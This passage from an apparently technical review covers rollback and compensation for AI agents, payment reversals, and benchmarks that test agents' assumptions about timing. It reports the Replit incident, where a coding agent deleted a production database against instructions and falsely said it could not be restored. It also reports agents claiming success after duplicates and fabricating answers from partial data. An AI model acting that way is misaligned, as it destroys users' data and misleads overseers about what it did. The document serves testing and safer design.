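Other people and programs may act on the result of an action before the agent undoes it. While the agent held the hotel room, the hotel may have turned another traveller away, and cancelling does not bring that traveller back. Similarly, a customer who is refunded for a double charge was still short of the money for a few days, and another payment may have failed because of it.

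Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, for instance in a backup, but the agent must also have the authority to write it back, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state.

Restoring the earlier state, even when possible, may destroy somebody else's work. Suppose an account holds $100, the agent wrongly subtracts $10, and a colleague then adds $50. Writing back the saved balance of $100 would erase the deposit, while adding $10 gives the correct $150. Helland and Campbell describe databases that, for this reason, record operations instead of old values.

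Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a later edit in all eight cases that had one. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, kept the later edit in the four cases where it was in a different paragraph. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

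A similar problem occurred in Git when an agent committed a change and a colleague committed another on top of it. The usual command to undo the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. An undo therefore needs a check, like any other write, such as "restore the old value only if the record still holds the value I wrote".

The compensating call can also fail. If each call fails 2 percent of the time, a ten-step rollback has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure. If a refund times out, the harness should retry it with the same idempotency key, as with any other write. The harness should also save its progress so it can resume after a crash, and pass the case to a person if a step keeps failing.

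### Who should choose the compensating action

Few agent systems can undo anything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes one of the early systems. In its travel example, models plan a trip to Berlin and Cologne and the user approves it. The system then turns the plan into a saga of five bookings, each paired with a cancellation. It also records which bookings depend on which, so after a failure it can cancel and replan only the affected part. Separate agents with short contexts check the results.

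Chang and Geng's tests from March 2025 show why outside records help. In one, friends were travelling to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05 pm, although the original schedule had Pat there at 12:40. But the tests were scheduling puzzles that the researchers discussed case by case, so the results show little about whether real cancellations would work.

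In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that SagaLLM relies on a model to find each compensating action and its inputs, which the model may invent. In RAC, software logs every tool call. After an error, it retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then has a model look for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and compensates for each step. Developers can declare which tool undoes another, such as *cancel_flight* for *book_flight*, in the agent's settings or the tool's description.

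Perera and colleagues compared the systems on three tasks with failures that the prompt did not mention. One had temporary machine faults, and another had permanent ones. In the third, an agent booked flights for three people, but the last booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Each system tried each task three times with each model.

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
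|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SagaLLM | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| RAC | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

RAC did best with the weaker model. With the stronger one, simple instructions worked just as well, and no system succeeded at the group booking. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code did not run until Perera and colleagues repaired it. When they removed SagaLLM's limits on one task, it replanned ten times and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

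The experiment does not settle whether a model or a log should choose the compensating action, because RAC used a model by default. On the two machine tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, whether it chose the pairs itself or used pairs that people had written. Perera and colleagues report no results with human-written pairs for the group booking.

A log is the better source for what happened and in what order, because it doesn't depend on a model's memory. Declaring in advance which action undoes which is also safer, because people can test the pairs before anything goes wrong. CoAgent does this by having each tool register its inverse.

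RAC has two further weaknesses. If it finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it can handle a sent email the same way as a line printed on the screen. If a compensation fails, the published algorithm stops the rollback without undoing the remaining steps.

### Limits of rollback

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, includes rollback among the ways to interrupt an agent and names three limits. One is that no later action can compensate for some effects, so the design requires explicit permission in advance for actions that cause them. Tallam acknowledges that this moves the problem to whoever writes the permissions.

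Saving the agent's state before each action also takes time and storage, and both increase as its context gets longer. Saving only what has changed since the last copy reduces both.

When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's action may require coordinating with the others. Tallam suggests checking for conflicts but does not specify how to detect them. The tests covered the software that makes permission decisions, using simulated agents and services, so they do not show how well rollback works in practice.

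### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data.

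In posts on 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that its rollback function did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, and added a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

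The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one can do just as much harm. In the hotel example, an agent that mistakes the non-refundable room for one with a $45 cancellation fee would book it despite a 9 percent chance of refusal. It would lose about $45 on average to avoid an average cost of less than $5.

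Labels that people write can be wrong too. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from AI. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original, and most of the new ratings that differed were stricter. The right label can also depend on circumstances. For example, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

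Developers should test each recovery path before an agent relies on it, for example by deleting a test database and restoring it. The harness should use the results of these tests, not the model's judgment, to classify how reversible each action is. After a mistake, the harness should block further writes by the agent and let a person try the restore, because new data may overwrite what is still recoverable. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a preview that would help that person by showing what a rollback would restore and marking the effects it cannot undo.

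### Chargebacks and returned payments

An agent can also do everything right and still have the result reversed. Helland and Campbell describe a customer who deposits a $100 cheque. The bank raises the balance from $1,000 to $1,100 at once because the customer is in good standing. When the cheque later bounces, the bank takes back the $100 and charges a $30 fee.

Electronic payments have similar reversals, and official rules limit how late they can come:

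| Payment | Usual time limit for a reversal |
|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard payment | 120 days for most fraud and customer disputes. If goods or services never arrive, the period can start on the expected delivery date |
| US bank debit under the rules of Nacha, the network's governing body | Two banking days for insufficient funds, and 60 days after settlement if a consumer did not authorise the debit |
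| Direct debit in euros under the European SEPA scheme | Eight weeks without a reason, and 13 months if the payer did not authorise it |

A traveller who pays by card for a flight six months ahead may therefore still be able to dispute the payment ten months after paying if the airline never provides the flight. The time limits vary with the reason for the dispute, and the card networks revise them. A model's memory of them may be out of date, so a person should keep the limits in the harness current.

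### Reserves and reopened cases

A shop can't wait four months to ship, so it needs a reserve to cover disputes. If it takes 20 card orders a day at $50 each and customers have 120 days to dispute them, 2,400 orders worth $120,000 are open to dispute at any given time. At a dispute rate of 0.5 percent, the shop should expect at most 12 more disputes on those orders. These would cost up to $600 in lost payments, plus up to $300 if each carries a $25 fee.

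A reserve of $900 covers only the average. One thief with a list of stolen cards can cause dozens of disputes at once, so the shop also needs a limit on new customers' orders. The harness should exclude the reserve from the available balance shown to the agent, or the agent may spend it on stock.

When a payment settles, the case should have a status such as "closed, reversible until 4 April", not just "closed". The agent's session will have ended long before then, so the harness has to store the case, including the payment's identifier, proof of delivery, the information the agent relied on and any later actions that depended on the payment, such as a commission paid to a partner. The harness should also check regularly for disputes, because a notice can get lost.

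When a reversal arrives, the harness finds the case by the payment's identifier and adds a new entry without changing the old one, so the record still shows that the payment had settled when the agent shipped the goods. It then stops any dependent action that has not happened yet, such as paying the partner's commission, and reopens the case with the deadline for a reply.

The agent or a person can then accept the loss or contest the dispute with the proof of delivery. The harness should block ordinary refunds while the dispute is open, because the bank may already have returned the customer's money, and the shop would then pay twice. If the shop wins, it gets the money back, so the harness should not treat the first reversal as final either.

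A single chargeback does not show that the agent was wrong to ship. A shop that estimates its chargeback rate at 0.5 percent should expect about ten chargebacks in 2,000 orders. If it gets forty, the estimate is probably too low, and the agent should use a higher one for future orders.

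## Testing an agent for hidden assumptions about time

A simulation can reveal an agent's synchrony assumptions before they cause an error such as a double refund, but only if the simulated world changes while the agent works. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) note in *GAIA2* that in most agent benchmarks nothing changes unless the agent acts. Every reading in such a benchmark is current, so an agent that assumes this does well.

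### A simulated world with a hidden log

FinalityBench, Sharma's benchmark on pending card payments, is a good model for a better test. Its method also suits other kinds of agent:

1. Write a hidden log of what really happens and when, such as "charge submitted at 0:10, charge settled at 5:00".
2. Derive the records that the agent can read from this log. Software sends each event to each business system as a message, and delays, drops, duplicates or reorders some of the messages.
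3. Put later reversals, such as chargebacks, in the log itself. A chargeback is a new event, so adding one changes the task and not just the messages.
4. Keep the clock running. In FinalityBench, each tool call takes a fixed amount of simulated time. A test of language models should also let time pass while the model thinks, as GAIA2 does.
5. After the agent stops, let the simulated world continue until nothing still pending can change the result.
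6. Grade the effects in the log, not the agent's own report.

Deriving the records from the log keeps them realistic, because the same fault looks different in each system. If a settlement message arrives twice, the payment processor marks its record "settled" twice, which leaves no visible sign. The ledger posts the payment twice and the bank feed shows two lines, so an agent can recognise the duplicate only by comparing systems.

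The faults also must not deliver a message before the event it describes. Sharma's first version swapped messages without restriction, so some gave away the outcome before it happened. The corrected version prevents this and swaps only messages that arrive within a minute of each other.

For the final step, FinalityBench calculates the merchant's position 30 simulated minutes after the start:

position = cash − cost of goods − money owed to the customer − dispute fee − handover fee

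Suppose an agent closes a $100 order as unpaid, and the charge settles afterwards. The merchant now holds $100 that it owes the customer and pays a $25 dispute fee, so it loses $25. Shipping the goods, which cost $60, would have earned $40. The mistake therefore cost the merchant $65, even if the agent's report that the payment had failed sounded reasonable.

An agent's own report is a poor basis for grading it. LIMBO's agents usually reported success even after creating a duplicate. Having another model judge the agent's behaviour is not very reliable either. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had two models sort 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "fabrication", and the models agreed on only 67 percent. The same models agreed on 94 percent when they compared each final answer with the true one.

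### Paired worlds

Paired worlds are two test cases that look identical to the agent when it must decide but have different hidden states. FinalityBench has 45 such pairs. In both worlds of a pair, all four business systems show the same records when the agent takes over, and the finality check returns "unknown". Later, the charge settles in one world and fails for good in the other. The merchant should ship the goods in the first world and keep them in the second, although the right first move may be to wait in both.

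The score for a pair is the average loss over its two worlds. An agent that commits immediately makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one. Ordinary accuracy hides this guessing because most charges settle, so an agent that always ships is usually right. The table compares five of Sharma's hand-written policies.

| Policy | Right in a single run, all tasks | Mean loss if the charge settles | Mean loss if it fails | Mean loss per pair |
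|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of a charge | 65.7% | $113.07 | $393.99 | $253.53 |
| Acts at random | 21.5% | $277.53 | $227.65 | $252.59 |
| Reads the processor's record once and commits | 14.0% | $453.46 | $0 | $226.73 |
| Alternates between reading and deciding (a ReAct loop) | 54.0% | $222.66 | $11.28 | $116.97 |
| Waits for the finality check (the finality gate) | 85.4% | $199.42 | $8.40 | $103.91 |

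Shipping at the first sign ranks second by accuracy among the eight policies that have no advance information, but last by paired loss, where it does no better than acting at random. The policy that reads the record once never ships, so it loses nothing when charges fail but does lose when they settle. Paired loss therefore penalises constant caution as well as haste.

It is surprisingly hard to make two worlds identical up to the decision. Test software usually takes its random choices, such as which message to drop, from one long sequence of random numbers. If one world uses an extra number, every later choice shifts, and the two worlds show different records before their outcomes exist. Sharma found three leaks of this kind:

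- The software drew a number only for the systems that would receive an event. A settlement goes to four systems and a failure to only one, so the two worlds used up different amounts of the sequence.
- It drew the delays of duplicate messages in the same way, which gave the two worlds different read lags.
- It drew one number for each pair of neighbouring messages that it might swap, and the two worlds had different numbers of messages.

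The corrected software draws numbers for every system, even those that don't need them, and ties each possible swap to the identities of the two messages. Sharma also had to change the comparison, because the two orders have different identification numbers, so a plain comparison always found a difference.

Before these repairs, only one of the 45 pairs was identical under all five random seeds (the starting points of the sequence), even after an average of 47 attempts per pair with new seeds. After the repairs, every pair worked on the first attempt. Developers of a new test can avoid the problem by computing each random choice from the seed and the message's identity, so that an extra event cannot change the other random choices.

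The comparison covers only what the agent can read when it takes over. Sharma did not prove that the worlds stay indistinguishable if the agent waits or reads the systems in an unusual order.

### Repeating each case

Testing an agent with one run per case can make it look more reliable than it is. In FinalityBench, different messages are lost and delayed under each seed. The ReAct loop was right in 54.0 percent of single runs but handled only 17.4 percent of tasks correctly under all five seeds. On the same measures, the strategy of shipping at the first sign fell from 65.7 to 32.7 percent, while the finality gate stayed at 85.4 percent.

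The ReAct loop is right when the message it needs happens to arrive. The gate's result could not change because it depends only on the finality check, which none of the faults affect. A team testing its own agent should therefore also make the check slow or unavailable in some cases.

Repeating the same cases does not replace testing a varied set. Sharma graded 14,445 episodes but treated them as 276 independent units, because the same tasks recur and the two halves of a pair are related. Using those 276 units, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gate's mean loss of $31.37 is $16.28 to $48.27.

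Language models' results also vary when nothing goes wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with simulated tools such as a file system and a travel service. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent after a timeout. That difference could be chance, though the timeout would seem very harmful if its figure were compared with a perfect score. Only removing a tool clearly did harm, lowering the figure to 39.9 percent.

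### Clocks that run while the model thinks

In GAIA2, time passes while the model generates text. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, in which messages and other events arrive on their own schedule. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab and must order one if nobody replies within three minutes.

GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 percent, but scored 0.0 percent on the time-critical tasks. When Froger and colleagues did not count its thinking time in the simulation, it scored 34.4 percent on those tasks. GPT-5 also did better on them with less reasoning, scoring 2.3 percent on the low setting and 5.2 percent on the minimal setting, where its overall score fell to 18.2 percent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models reason better but are not always faster, and a slow one such as Claude Fable 5.2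 would probably also miss many of these deadlines.

Testing an agent with a live clock shows that time caused a failure but not how. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separates the causes by running the same on-screen task in three modes. In Paused mode, the screen waits for the agent. In Replay mode, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts. In Live mode, the action has to be right when it arrives. The table shows the success rates of an agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B.

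| Task | Paused | Replay | Live | Cause of failure in Live mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a moving balloon | 100% | 100% | 0% | The balloon has moved on |
| Follow a trading signal | 100% | 100% | 0% | The signal has reversed |
| Click a notification | 100% | 100% | 0% | The click takes 5.3 seconds, and the notification disappears after 4 |

The agent met the deadline in the first two tasks, so speed alone does not explain those failures. Each task needs a different fix. In the balloon task, taking the click position from the newest screenshot raised success from 0 to 100 percent without changing the response time. The trading task requires a new decision, and the notification task requires a faster agent.

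Asking the model again can make the result worse. When a balloon moved at two pixels per second, the original click always hit, but restarting the model took so long that the new click always missed. A harness that rereads everything after each change could have the same problem.

Test runs that use a live clock are hard to compare because a slow server changes what the agent sees. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by releasing events when the task reaches a certain state. A main agent works while other agents carry out parts of its task, and their reports can arrive late, twice or out of date. For example, a seller's old offer may arrive after the main agent has saved a newer agreement at $42. Each of the 200 tasks has a hidden list of what the main agent must change, leave alone, avoid and check again after the report arrives.

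Nine agents scored between 19.2 and 45.1 out of 100 on handling the reports. They did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 8.6, although runs that ended before the report arrived also count as zero. Agents completed 26.0 percent of tasks when reports arrived one by one and 29.7 percent when they all arrived together at the end. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

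Zeng and colleagues also checked that their score measures how the model responds to the report. They replayed actions that the same model had chosen without seeing the report, and these scored between 3.7 and 16.1. Reference programs that knew the requirements scored above 96. Any new test should include both kinds of comparison, because a score that barely differs between them cannot measure much.

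Testers should also check the clock. *SCLATE* (2026) rebuilt GAIA2's event schedule in open software and compared it with the original. All 13,050 events occurred, and 98.7 percent of those that could be checked came at the specified delay. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which two models defuse a bomb together, offers both a running and a paused clock, so a team can measure how much thinking time hurts performance.

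### Quiet and loud failures

A stale reading looks like any other successful reading, so tests that simulate only error messages miss the failure that matters most here. Kraishan compared loud faults, such as timeouts and missing tools, with a quiet one, in which the tool returned a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with a loud fault but only 58.8 percent of those with a quiet one. Telling the agents to check every result made no clear difference in the two models that received this instruction.

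Reasoning models detected fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, by an average of 9.3 points, but changed their next action more often. The comparison covered three pairs of older models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3 percent of runs. One agent added up half the rows and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. When the system denied permission, agents reported the failure in 78.1 percent of runs and gave a wrong answer in 15.3 percent. A monitor that mostly used code to compare answers with the tools' output reduced wrong answers across all faults from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

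Teams also have to decide how often each fault should occur in a test. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) took the proportions from 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public projects that use the Model Context Protocol. In their mix, 71.2 percent of faults are explicit errors, 19.1 percent are wrong content and 9.7 percent are delays or missing responses. These are proportions of reported faults, and people are less likely to notice and report a wrong value than an explicit error. A test for hidden assumptions should therefore include a larger share of faults that raise no error.

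### Harmless changes as controls

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a program that always reported a problem would detect every fault. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8 percent of fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded. They detected 58.8 percent of quiet faults, only 32 percentage points above that false-alarm rate.

The same applies to actions. An agent can avoid paying twice by refusing every payment, and a guard can prevent unsafe writes by blocking every write to a changed record. ShiftGuard showed the drawback of such a guard by including a harmless version of each kind of change. Every fault in a test needs a counterpart in which something changes just as visibly but the planned action is still right. Otherwise the agent can pass by stopping whenever anything changes.

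### When the test itself is wrong

A test can introduce its own synchrony assumption by scoring too early. Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed tool calls, without a language model, to a service that confirmed each write before carrying it out. They ran 50 trials at each of four delays: 0, 25, 100 and 250 milliseconds. Scoring as soon as the calls ended recorded 50 successes in 200 trials, all in the trials with no delay. Waiting for each write to finish recorded 200 successes. If a test cannot wait long enough, it should record the result as unresolved.

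A late write can also spoil the next run. When two runs shared the same service, the first run's write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 cases. This never happened when each run stored its data under a different name. Waiting for the first write to finish and then restoring the original data also prevented this. Resetting the data without waiting is not enough, because the write may arrive after the reset.

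Sometimes the planned fault never occurs. In 118 of the 2,100 runs in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the software could not shorten the result it was meant to shorten, so nothing changed. Iannillo and colleagues found that no fault had occurred in 55 of 450 runs. Excluding those 55 runs raised the measured drop in task scores from 60 to 67 percent. A test should log each fault that takes effect and report runs in which none did separately.

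An agent may have no evidence that a fault has occurred. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an airline booking tool that reported a successful change but left the reservation as it was. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, it had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report. In 27 it saw the reservation only afterwards, and in 57 it never saw it.

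Those 57 agents could have looked, because He and colleagues included a case only if an agent could discover the truth with its ordinary tools before relying on the report. Not looking is therefore a failure, but unlike ignoring evidence, it can be remedied by having the harness reread the reservation after every change. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the true reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the true reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time.

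A correct final answer can also hide earlier errors. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes 3,175 runs in which researchers corrupted one tool result that a question-answering agent needed, then let it continue with uncorrupted tools. Of the runs they judged, 87.5 percent still reached the right answer, but 54.8 percent did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. This may be harmless when the agent only answers a question. An agent that has already sent a refund based on the bad evidence also has to reverse the refund, so the test must check every effect and not only the final state.

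The reference policy used for comparison can also be wrong. Sharma tried 1,215 simple plans on each of 40 tasks and found some that beat the reference policy on eight tasks. On six of those tasks, the plans exposed real defects in the reference, such as refunding an order that it should have shipped. The other two tasks involved later chargebacks, which the reference is not supposed to foresee.

### No test yet for blockchain reorganisations

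A search of research preprints found no test that subjects a language-model agent to a blockchain reorganisation. It did find *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on money-laundering investigations, and *CryptoFlowBench* (2026), which tests them on tracing funds.

A pair of simulated worlds would suit such a test well. Suppose a simulated Ethereum node shows a deposit of 10 ether in the latest block, and the depositor requests a swap that fails, so the agent owes a refund. In one world, the deposit becomes final about 16 minutes later. In the other, a competing branch replaces the block after 12 seconds, and the depositor reuses the deposit's transaction number for a different transaction so that the deposit cannot be included again. The node gives the same answers in both worlds until the block is replaced.

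The agent passes if it refunds the finalized deposit once and pays nothing for the one that disappeared. In this situation, THORChain refunded money it had never received. A third case could stop finality for an hour to test whether the agent keeps waiting or falls back on the latest block.

### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds that average $80. The agent can read the order and the list of past refunds, run a finality check on any payment or refund, send a refund with an idempotency key, wait, or hand the case to a colleague. Tool calls take as long as they do in FinalityBench, and the fees are also the same, at $18 for a handover and $25 for a dispute. The numbers and pass marks below are examples that a shop should adapt to its own costs.

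**Cases.** The team writes 60 versions of each of these five pairs, with different amounts, wording and timing:

| What the agent sees | Harmful world | Harmless world |
|---|---|---|
| The list shows no earlier refund | A colleague paid one 30 seconds ago, and the list lags by a minute | Nobody has paid one |
| The order qualifies for a refund | While the agent thinks, somebody rejects the return | While the agent thinks, somebody corrects the customer's name |
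| The customer cancels while the charge is pending | The charge fails | The charge settles |
| A refund has timed out and is not on the list | The service carries it out five minutes later | The service has dropped it |
| A notice of a bank dispute arrives | It concerns this order | It concerns another order by the same customer |

No further refund should take effect in a harmful world, while the customer should receive exactly one in a harmless world. In each of the first four pairs, the two worlds look identical when the agent first reads the records. In the fifth pair, they differ only in the order number on the notice, which tests whether the agent stops for a dispute unrelated to the refund.

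The team adds 100 ordinary refunds in which nothing changes and 20 cases in which the customer disputes the original charge weeks after a correct refund. The agent loses no points for that refund, but the harness must reopen the case and contest the dispute with proof of payment. The agent runs each of the 720 total cases five times.

In half of the pairs, the software also delays, drops or duplicates messages, with a 30 percent chance of each fault. Both worlds in a pair get the same faults. Some cases return an explicit error, such as code 500 after a successful refund, and some make the finality check slow or unavailable. The clock runs while the model is processing, and the team repeats every case once with the clock paused.

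Before the first run, a reference program with access to the log should pass every case, and programs that always pay, always refuse or always hand over should fail. The software also compares the two worlds in each pair after replacing the identification numbers. Each run gets its own data, and scoring starts only when every pending request has ended.

**Measures and pass marks.**

| Measure | Pass mark |
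|---|---|
| Harmful worlds with a wrong or duplicate refund in any of the five runs | 0 of 300 |
| Runs of harmless and ordinary cases with exactly one refund and no handover | At least 95% |
| Cases with the right payments in all five runs | At least 90% |
| Mean loss per pair | Below $5 |
| Drop in success from the paused to the running clock | At most 3 points |
| Final reports that match the log | At least 99% |

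The first mark is strict because a small test provides little evidence. If the agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Versions of a case that differ only in wording are not really independent, so the team also needs to vary the circumstances. The third mark corresponds to a success rate of about 98 percent per run, if errors are independent.

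The $5 mark rules out all three fixed policies. Paying every refund loses $80 in each harmful world, or an average of $40 across each pair. Handing over every case loses $18. Refusing every refund loses $12.50, because in the harmless worlds the shop owes the refund anyway and loses only the $25 dispute fee. Since refusing loses the least of the three, the plan also needs the second mark, which measures whether customers get the money they are owed.

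For each failed run, the log should contain the fault, when it took effect, and when the agent could first have seen evidence of it. If the agent never looked, the harness can do the read-back or finality check itself. If the agent saw the evidence and ignored it, the team should enforce the rule in code or try another model. If no evidence existed before the write, as in the second pair, the refund needs a guard. If the agent fails only with the running clock, it may need a faster model or a fresh read just before it pays.

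An agent that passes can start paying real refunds under a low daily limit. The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the harness or a tool changes, even if another company made the change. For example, a shop that pays refunds on Ethereum should repeat it when its node provider changes its definition of a *safe* block.
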